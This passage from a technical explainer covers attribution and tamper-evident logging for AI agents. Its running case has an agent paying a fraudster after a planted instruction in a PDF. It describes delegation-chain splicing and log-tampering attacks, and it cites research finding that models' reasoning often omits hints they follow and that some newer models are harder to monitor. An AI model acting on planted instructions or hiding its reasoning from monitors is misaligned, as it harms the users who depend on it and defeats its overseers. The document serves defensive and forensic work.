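                            "current_actor": "agent/mail-reader",
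                            "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 2 } }
```

In RFC 8693, the outermost `act` identifies the current actor, while Raut keeps the first agent there for the whole transaction. Log-reading software written for one format would identify the wrong agent in the other. The field names have also changed, and an April 2026 text of *Transaction Tokens For Agents* put the agent in an `actor` field.

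If a third agent stood between P and R, Raut's block would count it but not name it. Its identifier would appear only in `req_wl`, which also lists gateways and ordinary services. The design also depends on replacement tokens, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues caution that replacing transaction tokens may defeat the tokens' main purpose.

McGuinness keeps the nested chain of RFC 8693 but gives each actor an issuer field, which shows who controls the namespace of its identifier, and usually a type such as `ai_agent` or `service`. He also objects to the common practice of inferring the agent from `client_id`, the identifier under which a program is registered with the authorisation server. Kasselman and colleagues use `client_id` to identify the agent. This works if P has its own registration, but if the company registers its agent platform once and runs all 12 agents through it, `client_id`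 identifies the agent no better than `svc-procurement` does. An explicit actor field is therefore safer for a long-lasting record.

### Tying Dana's approval to the payment

P's chat window might show Dana a button labelled "Pay 48,000 euros?" Kasselman and colleagues forbid the agent to treat her click alone as authorisation. Like the logged confirmation in Zhao's example, the click proves only that something happened in the agent's interface. They require an authorisation server to issue a verifiable grant for the approval.

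One way to do this uses an OpenID protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA):

1. P's harness asks the authorisation server for permission to make the payment.
2. The server decides that a payment of this size needs confirmation and sends a notification to an authenticator app on Dana's phone.
3. Dana approves or refuses there, without exposing her credentials to P.
4. If she approves, the server records her decision and issues a token for the payment.

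Dana's approval covers the account number only if the phone displays it and the token contains it. If the notification mentions only "a payment by the procurement agent", the record will show that Dana allowed some payment, and the fraudster's account could still be substituted afterwards. The company should therefore put the amount and account in both the notification and the signed details, and have the payment tool refuse any order that differs from them. The authorisation server's log should link the approval to the resulting token's identifier.

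Kasselman and colleagues note that CIBA supports only requests that the client starts, which doesn't suit a confirmation that becomes necessary in the middle of an agent's task. They say this may need further design work.

The company also has to know which agent Dana approved when she first granted access. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes adding the agent's identifier to the consent request and requiring the agent to authenticate itself before it receives a token. This would stop the stock-ordering agent on the same platform from using Dana's consent for P.

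### Failures and the traces they leave

Suppose the payment tool skips its exchange and passes token D straight to the bank connector. Kasselman and colleagues advise against this because it makes theft of the token more likely. It also leaves the payment tool out of the record, because the connector logs the call as made by P. An investigator can detect this because D-504 appears in the logs of two services and its audience is the payment tool, not the connector. A connector that checks the audience would refuse the call and log the refusal. Looking for a token in the logs of two services doesn't work for transaction tokens, because services are supposed to forward them.

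R could drop itself from the chain by exchanging token B without an actor token. The new token might then identify Dana alone, and the mail tool would log that Dana read the supplier's email. If the authorisation server authenticated R during the exchange, its log would show that R requested the new token. But RFC 8693 makes this authentication optional, and without it even the server might be unable to identify the requester.

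A company may have a legitimate reason to shorten a chain, such as hiding the names of its internal agents from a bank. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) defines six profiles, some of which disclose the full path and others only part of it or only the current actor. If the company and the bank agree on a profile, an investigator can at least tell which actors the chain should have contained.

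An attacker can also combine genuine tokens into a false history. In February 2026, Chhaya described this attack to the IETF's OAuth group in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. The authorisation server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. Suppose an attacker controls R, which holds token B, and has copied the stock-ordering agent's credential from a shared log. R submits both, and the server issues a correctly signed token in which P appears to have passed Dana's task to the stock-ordering agent. The mail tool's log now records that agent as the reader, although it did nothing.

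Chhaya also includes a version in which the other agent cooperates and hands over its credential. The resulting history is less clearly false, because one agent really has passed the task to another, though without permission. A stolen credential is more serious for attribution because it shifts blame to an agent that took no part.

The `may_act` field in token B permits only R to act next, so a server that compares the field with the actor token would refuse this exchange. But RFC 8693 also allows the server to compare it with the program making the request, and R would pass that check. Chhaya says the field makes splicing harder but doesn't fully prevent it if the permitted agent is compromised. He also recommends that companies keep a separate register of delegations and check incoming chains against it. An investigator should look for exchanges in which the authenticated requester differs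 from the actor named in the new token, then check whether that actor's own log contains a matching call.

Two further drafts would add signatures to the individual steps. In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), a signed entry records which authorisation server added each actor. This would not expose the stolen credential, because the server did add the stock-ordering agent. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) has each actor sign its own step and the target it authorised, and links the signatures in a hash chain. The attacker would then need the stock-ordering agent's private key as well as its credential.

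Chains also break between companies. Dana's bank has no reason to accept a token from `auth.corp.example` unless the bank and the company have agreed on it. With the IETF's cross-domain mechanism, the bank connector obtains a signed grant from its own company's server and presents it to the bank's server, which issues its own access token. If the bank doesn't recognise the company's issuer, its server refuses the grant and logs the rejected request. The company may then use a shared API key to make its payments, but the bank's record will then identify only the company, not Dana or P.

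Even a successful crossing between trust domains makes an investigation harder. A transaction token is valid in only one domain, so the company and the bank need a shared reference, such as an invoice number, to match their entries. Both organisations may also have an agent called `procurement`, and the issuer field in McGuinness's profile distinguishes them. The March version also requires the receiving server to check that the issuer controls the names it uses.

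An agent that runs on a schedule may have no user behind it at all. If P starts a payment run at 02:00 on its own authority, its token should have P as the subject and no actor:

`02:00:04 sub=agent/procurement act=- create_payment ...`

Raut follows this pattern. Tulshibagwale and colleagues, however, also allow an internal service to request a transaction token in the name of a user it chooses from information it has. The request may identify the user only by an unsigned object containing their name, provided that the token service authenticates the requester and permits the request. The 02:00 payment could then appear under Dana's name even though she was asleep. The `req_wl` field would identify the scheduler, but someone reading a log that kept only `sub` could think Dana had asked for the payment. The company should record the schedule's identifier and the person who approved it, and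 not use an absent employee as the subject.

### Status of the standards and drafts

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months. A working group draft has the backing of an IETF working group but still needs approval from the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG). The IESG invited final comments on the cross-domain mechanism until 11 May 2026, and *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reports that the IESG had approved it by June.

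| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Token exchange, Jones and colleagues | Published standard (RFC 8693) |
| Cross-domain identity chaining | Approved; awaiting publication as of June |
| Transaction tokens, Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working group has reached consensus; submission to the IESG planned for December |
| Transaction tokens for agents, Raut | Individual draft; May version expired on 23 November |
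| Actor profile, McGuinness | Individual draft; April version expired on 1 November |
| Actor receipts, McGuinness | Individual draft, intended as experimental; April text expired on 29 October |
| Actor-signed hop proofs, McGuinness | Individual draft; current until 5 January 2027 |
| Verifiable actor chains, Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft; current until 17 December |
| Consent that names the agent, Senarath and Dissanayaka | Individual draft; August 2025 version expired in February |

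Dana's company can build on token exchange now and plan for transaction tokens. If it adopts fields from the individual drafts, it should store the draft's name and version with each log entry, because an investigator may otherwise interpret `act` under the wrong rules.

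## Deciding what to record about each tool call

With these tokens, the company can log that P made the payment for Dana. An investigator will also want to know what P asked for, what the payment tool did, and what P had read beforehand. The log will contain this only if each entry has fields for it.

### An entry for the 48,000-euro payment

A full entry might look like this, with shortened hashes:

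```
entry       E-9041  task=T-88  txn=9c41-0412  time=14:07:31
actor       agent/procurement
proposed    create_payment INV-2217 48000.00 EUR to ...7731
policy      payment-rules v12: allow (invoice approved, amount matches)
approval    dana 11:20, shown "Approve INV-2217, 48000.00 EUR?": yes
executed    create_payment INV-2217 48000.00 EUR to ...7731
result      accepted by bank, reference BK-55120
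inputs      mail summary from R, sha256:71be..., see entry E-9038
            invoice list, sha256:c02d..., see entry E-9035
code        agent 4.2, payment tool 2.8, model name and version,
            standing instructions sha256:9fa3...
delegation  dana > agent/procurement, token D-504
```

The top two lines identify the entry and the agent. Each of the other fields lets an investigator answer a question they couldn't answer without it.

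| Missing field | Question that stays open |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | Did the model choose this account, or did other software change it later? |
| Policy check and version | Which rule let the payment through? |
| Approval | Who agreed to the payment, and what did they see? |
| Executed call | What did the payment tool send to the bank? |
| Result | Did the bank accept the order? |
| Input sources | Where did the account number come from? |
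| Code versions | Which software, model and instructions produced the call? |
| Delegation | For whom was P acting? |

The policy version matters because the company will probably tighten its rules after the fraud. An investigator who checked the payment against the new rules would wrongly conclude that P had bypassed them.

The approval field includes the text that Dana saw, which did not mention the account. An entry that said only "approved by dana" would not show that omission. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made them differ from the action that followed.

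R appears under inputs but not under delegation, just as it was missing from tokens D and E. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* likewise separates the graph of who passed authority to whom from the graph of where content came from.

Calls that the company's rules block need entries too. Three blocked payments to the same unknown account might be the earliest sign that someone is feeding P false invoices. AARM requires a receipt, meaning a signed record of the action, even when the system denies or postpones the action. A postponed action gets another receipt when someone resolves it or the time limit expires.

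### When the proposed and executed calls differ

In Dana's case the two calls match, but software between the model and the bank can change a call. AARM specifies a system that checks each action before it runs and then allows it, denies it, modifies it, postpones it or asks a person. Under "modify", the action goes ahead with different parameters. Suppose the company had a rule that replaces any account number with the one in its supplier register:

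```
proposed    create_payment INV-2217 48000.00 EUR to ...7731
policy      supplier-register v3: modify (account replaced)
executed    create_payment INV-2217 48000.00 EUR to ...2046
```

The real supplier would get its money. If the log contained only the executed call, the payment would look normal and nobody would learn that P had tried to pay a fraudster. That matters because the next planted instruction might ask for something that no rule covers. If the log contained only the proposed call, it would show a fraudulent payment that never took place.

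The error can also occur after the model's request. A compromised payment tool could replace a correct account with a wrong one, and a log without the proposed call would make P appear responsible. The harness might also resend a request after a timeout and turn one proposal into two payments. Each execution should therefore have its own entry that refers to the proposal.

### Three published field lists

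Nobody has yet settled which fields are essential. The July 2026 IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a minimum for audit events, and AARM, from February 2026, lists what a receipt must contain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a prototype that records eight fields for each event.

| Information | IETF draft minimum | AARM receipt | Flight Recorder event |
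|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | Authenticated identifier | Agent and service identities, privileges | Not among the eight fields |
| User | If the agent acts for one | Yes | Only if the user is the approver |
| Proposed call | Tool and requested action | Tool, operation, parameters | Tool and arguments |
| Policy check | Decision | Decision, matching policy, reason | Verdict of each check, policy version |
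| Approval | No | Approver, decision, time | Approver, prompt shown, time |
| Executed call | No | No separate copy | Exact command and parameters |
| Result | No | Result or error | Return value, changes or error |
| Input sources | No | Session context at the time | Sources with hashes, earlier tool outputs |
| Code versions | No | No | Agent, tool wrappers, packages |
| Delegation | User or system only | Identities, but no chain | Requesting agent, its log entry, scope |
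| Also required | Risk state, revocations and their causes | Postponements, signature | Environment, such as test or production |

The IETF's minimum fields mainly record access decisions. They would show that P asked to create a payment for Dana and that the system allowed it, but not whether the money was sent or what P had read. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that operators be able to reconstruct an agent's whole task, including intermediate calls and resulting actions, but their minimum fields would not be enough for that.

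AARM has the fullest account of identity, but it requires only one set of parameters. After a "modify" decision, a receipt could include every required field without showing whether the parameters are from before or after the change. The Flight Recorder keeps both versions of the call. Its code field covers the agent program and its packages but doesn't mention the language model or the standing instructions.

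Dana's company could start with the Flight Recorder's eight fields and add AARM's identities, the model version and a hash of the standing instructions. It should also record the risk state from the IETF list, which would show whether anyone had reported P's credential as stolen before the payment.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and looked for the relevant policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup on the policy field returned only the correct one. When they looked for a delegation instead, the text search returned 13 matches, again with one correct. The gain in practice is probably smaller, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and a mature audit system would do better than a plain text search.

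Many companies already trace their agents with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through software. It represents each step as a span, which has a start time, an end time and a link to the step that triggered it. Its conventions for generative AI define standard names for steps such as invoking an agent and executing a tool.

Traces help developers find faults, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that tracing tools assume a cooperative operator and a log that can change. Operators often keep only a sample of traces, which may not include Dana's payment. The company should put the trace's identifier in the log entry and keep the entry itself as the record.

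### Recording why the model made the call

The inputs field lists what P's prompt contained but doesn't show why the model chose that account number. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the company could log this text, which researchers call a chain of thought.

In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that operators monitor an agent's internal processes, including its reasoning, as well as its inputs and outputs. They also suggest flagging cases in which an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions.

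Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the Flight Recorder. They argue that its form varies between providers and model versions, that it can expose private data or intellectual property, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. The company can check its contract for such a ban. It may also have less to log than it expects. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a test of thirty models by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the newest closed models expose only a summary of their reasoning.

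Even a complete and permitted trace may not reflect what drove the action. Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to a question. They select the cases in which the model follows the hint and check whether its reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 such cases from 12 models with downloadable weights:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
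|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

If P behaved similarly, a log of its messages to Dana would miss much of what its reasoning contained. But even if the reasoning didn't mention the PDF, the PDF could still have influenced what P did. The study counted keywords, so a mention of the hint doesn't prove that the model gave it as its reason.

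Other tests have produced much lower rates. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The Redwood test could not reproduce the DeepSeek figures. A newer model rated the reasoning in the same transcripts as considerably more faithful than an older judge had, so part of the difference may come from how faithfulness was measured. In the Redwood test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also rarely mentioned the hints they followed.

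Experiments that alter a model's reasoning give more direct evidence of whether the reasoning affects its actions. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small models to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Without reasoning, 49% of one model's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, as did 40% of the other's. When the models reasoned first, the figures fell to 6% and 4%.

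The researchers then replaced each model's reasoning with text it had written for an otherwise identical case in which the file was unlocked. With the swapped text, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104. Neither had moved it when using its own reasoning, so the text influenced the action. In a harder version, where a file's lock had changed since the model last saw its status, swapping the reasoning still redirected the older model but had little effect on the newer one.

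Reasoning can also justify a choice the model has already begun to make. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier could predict whether the model would call a tool, scoring above 90% on a measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

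The researchers then changed the activations to push the model towards or away from a tool call. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often included a justification for the new choice. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model's output was an explanation that it could not play music. After the change, the model generated reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

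The two studies are compatible, since a model may lean towards an action before it writes anything and still take the action's details from what it writes. Both mainly used models with four to nine billion parameters, so neither shows how often this happens in the larger model that P probably uses.

Reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found it substantially harder to monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning than earlier models. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI's report on the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, when Astra misbehaves, its reasoning contains less incriminating information. Google DeepMind likewise described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though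 it said the reasoning remained legible. A company that relied on reasoning traces could lose evidence by upgrading P's model.

Even so, traces are useful for raising alarms. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, whose tests predate Astra, found that monitors with access to the reasoning did far better than those with access only to actions and outputs. Davies and Bearman also report that OpenAI thinks its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

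*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on OpenAI's tests, argues that for most practical purposes a trace needn't faithfully describe the model's computation, as long as it helps people identify what they are looking for. That standard is reasonable for an alarm, which is useful even if it misses some cases, but it is too weak for attribution, because an investigator has to establish what caused a particular payment.

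Suppose P's reasoning included "use the new account from the mail summary". This would show that the model produced those words before the payment, and it would give the investigator a reason to examine R's summary. It would not prove that the summary caused the payment, or that P would have paid a different account without it. If the reasoning mentioned only the invoice, the investigator would still have to examine the summary and the PDF.

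The company should therefore keep the model's reasoning where its contract allows, but store it apart from the log entry and label it as model-written text. The label should also show whether the text is the full trace or a summary. The harness should fill in the inputs field from what it actually put in the prompt, never from the model's description of what it used. It should also save the exact prompt and the model's output and settings, which an investigator would need to run the step again.

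### Hashing the same bytes every time

A hash depends on the exact bytes of an entry, and software can write the same information in different bytes. These two lines are in JSON, a common text format for data:

```
{"amount":48000,"currency":"EUR"}       33 bytes
{"currency":"EUR","amount":48000.0}     35 bytes
```

Most payment software would treat the two lines as the same amount, but their SHA-256 hashes differ. If the company hashed the first line and its database later returned the second, an auditor's check would fail, and an entry nobody had tampered with would look altered.

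The remedy is canonical serialisation, a set of rules that gives each entry exactly one sequence of bytes. AARM requires the signature on a receipt to cover the receipt's canonical form. The Flight Recorder uses deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for the order of fields and the encoding of numbers. For companies that prefer JSON, RFC 8785 defines a canonical version. The security agencies want tool results in a form people can read, so a company that chooses CBOR also needs a viewer.

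These formats still leave some ambiguities. CBOR's deterministic rules do not convert text to a single form, although Bindschaedler and colleagues list differences in Unicode, the standard for encoding text, among the problems that CBOR avoids. The "ü" in a supplier's name can be one character or a "u" followed by a separate mark, and the two versions produce different hashes. CBOR also encodes the whole number 48000 and the decimal 48000.0 differently. The company should use one text form and store amounts as whole cents. It should also keep the original bytes of each entry, so that an auditor can check them without rebuilding the entry from a database.

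### Keeping large or sensitive content outside the entry

A tool call may return a long contract, and its arguments may contain bank details. The Flight Recorder keeps this content, called the payload, in a separate store that it can encrypt. The log holds a small record with the tool's name, the time, a sequence number and the payload's hash. An auditor can check the payload against that hash, and the company can erase personal data without rewriting the log.

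Each encrypted payload has its own key, so the company could let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. The software derives these keys from one key per batch of events, and anyone who obtains that batch key can read the whole batch. The tool's name and the time stay readable, so a name like `dismiss_employee` could reveal something sensitive.

A hash doesn't hide short or predictable values well. An ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers within minutes and find the one that matches. The company should add a long random value to such data before hashing it and keep that value with the payload.

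The harness should keep passwords, keys and full tokens out of even the encrypted store. It has to remove them before it hashes the payload, or the stored payload will not match the hash.

The company also has to keep the payloads for as long as it may need them. If it lost the PDF, the hash would prove that R had read some particular file, but nobody could recover the instruction inside it.

### Storage for 10,000 calls a day

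The security agencies warn about log sizes and recommend storage-efficient logging. In the Flight Recorder's synthetic tests, a complete event took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain JSON entry. At 10,000 calls a day, 512 bytes per call comes to about 5 megabytes a day, or 1.9 gigabytes a year. Dana's entry has longer identifiers and more hashes, so the estimate below allows 2 kilobytes per entry. It also assumes 20 kilobytes for each call's arguments and result, 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a prompt of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per token. It excludes compression, backups and attachments.

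| Stored for each call | Size per call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | 2 KB | 20 MB | 7.3 GB |
| Arguments and result | 20 KB | 200 MB | 73 GB |
| Reasoning | 4 KB | 40 MB | 15 GB |
| Full prompt | 400 KB | 4 GB | 1.5 TB |

The full prompts take up most of the space, although each one largely repeats the one before it. The company can store each message, document and tool result once and list their hashes in order in the entry, so an investigator can rebuild the prompt exactly. The total then falls from about 4.3 gigabytes a day to roughly 260 megabytes, plus a small amount for the lists and for text that users type. Attachments could easily exceed that. If R opened 500 one-megabyte PDFs a day, they would add 500 megabytes.

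## Making changes to the log detectable

Suppose an administrator at Dana's company is working with the fraudster. A week after the payment, the administrator opens the log database and edits entry E-9041 so that Dana appears to have approved the new account number. The entry is still complete, but an investigator would now blame Dana. The company can make such an edit detectable, though the difficulty depends on what else the administrator controls.

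### Linking entries in a hash chain

The simplest protection is a hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and the double bar joins two strings of bytes. The chain starts from a fixed value h_0, such as a string of zeros. For four entries around the payment, with invented and much shortened hashes, it looks like this:

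```
e1  R opens the PDF                   h1 = H(0000 || e1) = 3fa1
e2  R sends its summary to P          h2 = H(3fa1 || e2) = b70c
e3  P pays 48,000 euros to ...7731    h3 = H(b70c || e3) = 92de
e4  P reports the payment to Dana     h4 = H(92de || e4) = 5c48
```

If the administrator edits e3, its hash changes, say to `1b66`. An auditor who recomputes the chain will see that this doesn't match the stored `92de`. The administrator could overwrite the stored value too, but then e4 would no longer produce `5c48`, because the recorder hashed e4 together with `92de`. Deleting e2 or swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

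Deleting the last entry, e4, goes undetected because no later hash depends on it, so the first three entries still verify. Someone who controls the whole log can also edit e3 and recompute h3 and h4, and the chain will still verify because hashing requires no secret. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions on agents' tool calls. Kodathala notes that a privileged user's rewrite of the entire log is detectable only if someone has anchored the latest hash elsewhere.

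A chain also forces events into one sequence, even though P may make several tool calls at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder passes simultaneous calls through a single writer and can tag them as a group. Without the tag, an investigator might assume that an earlier entry led to a later one when the two calls merely finished in that order.

### Replacing and destroying keys

To stop a rewrite, the recorder can add a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry. A MAC is a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. But if the key stays on the logging machine, whoever takes over the machine gets the key as well. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed this by using each key for one entry and then destroying it. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the method they set out in *Cryptographic Support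 for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* works like this:

1. Before logging starts, the logging machine shares a secret key A1 with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry e1, the logging machine computes h1 and adds the tag MAC(A1, h1).
3. It hashes A1 to get the next key, A2, and erases A1.
4. It repeats this for every entry. The trusted machine still has A1, so it can derive all the keys and check every tag.

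Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has logged e4 and finds A5. To forge a new tag for the payment, the intruder would need A3, which can't be computed from A5 without reversing the hash function. Checking all the tags will therefore expose any edit to an entry logged before the break-in. Later entries have no protection, because the intruder can use A5 to compute A6 and every key after it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can change this, since the intruder now controls what the machine writes.

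An intruder who arrives after the machine has tagged e4 but before it has erased A4 can still forge e4. In an agent's log, the entry an investigator most needs may be the one recording the tool call that let the attacker in. The recorder should therefore write and tag each proposed call before it runs, and log the result in a separate entry afterwards.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this kind of protection, called forward integrity. Bellare and Yee's scheme also uses changing keys, and it numbers the entries. Ma and Tsudik found that both schemes are vulnerable to truncation and to what they call delayed detection.

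In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the latest entries, which are the most likely to show the break-in. If e3 and e4 disappear, e1 and e2 still verify. The intruder can't continue the log from there, because the next entry would need a tag made with A3. But agents work irregularly, so a trusted machine that doesn't know how many entries to expect can't tell whether entries were deleted or the agent was inactive. A finished log is safer because, in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key, after which nobody can forge a closing entry at an earlier point.

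A delayed detection attack can succeed when an auditor recomputes the chain but asks the trusted machine to verify only the final tag, assuming it covers everything before it. An intruder with A5 can edit e3, recompute the hashes and add an e5 with a valid tag. The check succeeds even though the old tags on e3 and e4 no longer match their entries. The auditor has to check every tag to find the edit.

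Ma and Tsudik address this by combining each new tag into one running tag and erasing the individual tags. An intruder who arrives after e4 finds a single tag for all four entries and can't remove e3 and e4 from it. But checking any one entry then requires checking the whole log. The company would also have to keep old copies of the running tag out of its backups, or an intruder could restore the log as it stood on an earlier day.

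These schemes protect the company against intruders and against administrators who can't reach the trusted machine. They give the bank no assurance about the company itself, because whoever holds A1 can derive every key and forge the entire log. If the company used signatures instead of MACs, the bank could check the entries without help, but it would still have to trust that the company had erased its old signing keys.

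### Verifying one entry with a Merkle tree

If the bank wants to check only the disputed payment, a hash chain would require it to work through every event between that payment and the latest hash it trusts. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that proving one random event belongs to a log of 80 million events could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, while their own design needs 3 kilobytes.

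It uses a Merkle tree. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. In this tree for eight entries, asterisks mark the hashes that the bank needs in order to check the payment, e3:

```
                        root
                 /                \
              E                      F*
           /     \                /     \
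         A*       B             C        D
        /  \     /  \          /  \     /  \
      L1   L2  L3   L4*      L5   L6  L7   L8
      |    |   |    |        |    |   |    |
      e1   e2  e3   e4       e5   e6  e7   e8
```

The company sends the bank e3 and the three marked hashes, and the bank computes:

```
L3   = H(00 || e3)
B    = H(01 || L3 || L4)
E    = H(01 || A  || B)
root = H(01 || E  || F)
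```

If the result equals the root that the bank already has, then e3 is the third entry in that log and nobody has altered it since the recorder computed the root. The three hashes form an inclusion proof, which reveals nothing about the other entries except their hashes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving that one entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

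The prefixes 00 and 01 follow *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use. Without the prefixes, someone could join A and B into a 64-byte string and present it as a log entry, since its hash would be E.

The root changes as the log grows, so the bank also has to check that each new root still covers the old entries. Suppose it saved the root when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and the company sends a consistency proof made up of C, D and E. The bank checks two equations:

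```
old root = H(01 || E || C)
new root = H(01 || E || H(01 || C || D))
```

Unless someone has broken the hash function, both can hold only if the first six entries are the same in the two versions. If the company had changed e3 in the meantime, no choice of three hashes would satisfy both. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit on the size of such a proof, which is 21 hashes for a million entries.

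The proofs expose tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach treat the keeper of the log as completely untrusted and assume at least one honest auditor. Whoever submits an event receives a signed root and must pass it to the auditors immediately, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can alter it without being detected. In Dana's case, the payment tool could submit the entry for the payment and forward the signed root to the company's outside auditors.

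Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, fast enough to log the company's 10,000 daily tool calls in about six seconds.

When a certificate log accepts a certificate, its operator returns a signed promise to add it to the tree within a fixed time. If the certificate is still missing after that, the promise is evidence against the operator. A payment tool that held a similar promise for E-9041 could prove that the log's keeper had received the entry. *Right to History* (2026) applies the general pattern of certificate logs to actions that agents take through a computer's operating system.

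### Showing different histories to different readers

A dishonest company could keep two versions of its log that agree up to e2 and then diverge. It could show the bank a version in which P requested the supplier's real account, which would make the wrong payment the bank's mistake, and show its insurer the true version, in which P requested the account ending in 7731. Both versions have valid chains, trees and signatures, and each reader can obtain every proof they ask for. Showing different readers conflicting versions of a log is called equivocation, or a fork.

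The bank and the insurer must compare what they received to discover that the company gave them different versions of the log. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the company, prove misconduct. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing methods can miss this in a certificate log, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a way to compare what different readers were shown.

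Readers can pass roots among themselves, which Crosby and Wallach call gossip. The company can also anchor its log by publishing each root where every reader will look and the company can't change it. Anchoring also defeats the rewrite and the truncation attack, because the published root still covers the original entries. If the company had anchored a root on the evening of the payment, the administrator's edit a week later would fail the first check against that root.

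An anchor doesn't protect entries that are newer than the latest published root. It also can't correct an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it or, as Zhao emphasises, reveal an event that never entered the log.

### Whom each kind of anchor requires a reader to trust

A log that the company runs alone can be tamper-evident, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers still have to trust the company. The alternatives shift some or all of that trust to somebody else.

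| Where the root goes | Whom a reader has to trust | How the company could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the storage, often the company | Replace the whole device, or show a different one |
| Signed digest sent to other parties | The holder of the signing key | Sign a different digest for each recipient |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Persuade the operator to show different views |
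| Timestamping service | The service | Obtain timestamps for two histories and show only one |
| Public blockchain | The network, to stay available and keep its history | Publish a second history from another account |

Write-once storage is the only option in the table that physically prevents deletion. Schneier and Kelsey observe that cryptography can't prevent deletion and that doing so takes hardware, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Products that enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks are weaker, because an insider with full access may bypass the software.

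A signed digest is a signed summary of the log at one moment. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in cloud accounts, links its signed digest files in a chain. These digests would be adequate evidence in a dispute between Dana's company and its bank if both trust Amazon. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that they aren't adequate if the cloud provider is a party to the dispute.

A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time, usually in the RFC 3161 format. The signature proves that the hash existed by then, but the service doesn't check for competing versions of the log. The company therefore has to send each timestamped root to the log's readers promptly. If it waits until a dispute has begun, it can choose which version to send.

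Several recent agent systems do not use a blockchain. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a complete agent session, adds an RFC 3161 timestamp and enters it in a separate Merkle log for each customer. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a tool mainly for certifying research results that can also record agents.

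In K-Veritas, an outside server signs the first entry in the session, which contains the start time. The agents' actions follow in a hash chain, and the server signs the final hash when the session ends. If an operator later removes the last entry or rewrites the chain, the final hash will no longer match the one the server signed. But until the session ends, the server has signed only the first entry, so long sessions need signatures along the way. Without them, if an agent ran for three days and the machine crashed on the third, nothing outside the machine would establish the order or content of the agent's actions.

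Companies can also anchor their logs in each other's. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange their latest chain hashes, so that a rewritten log would no longer match a hash held by another machine. Dana's company and its bank could attach these hashes to messages they already send, with almost no extra work. This would fail only if the two colluded, which is unlikely when they are in a dispute with each other.

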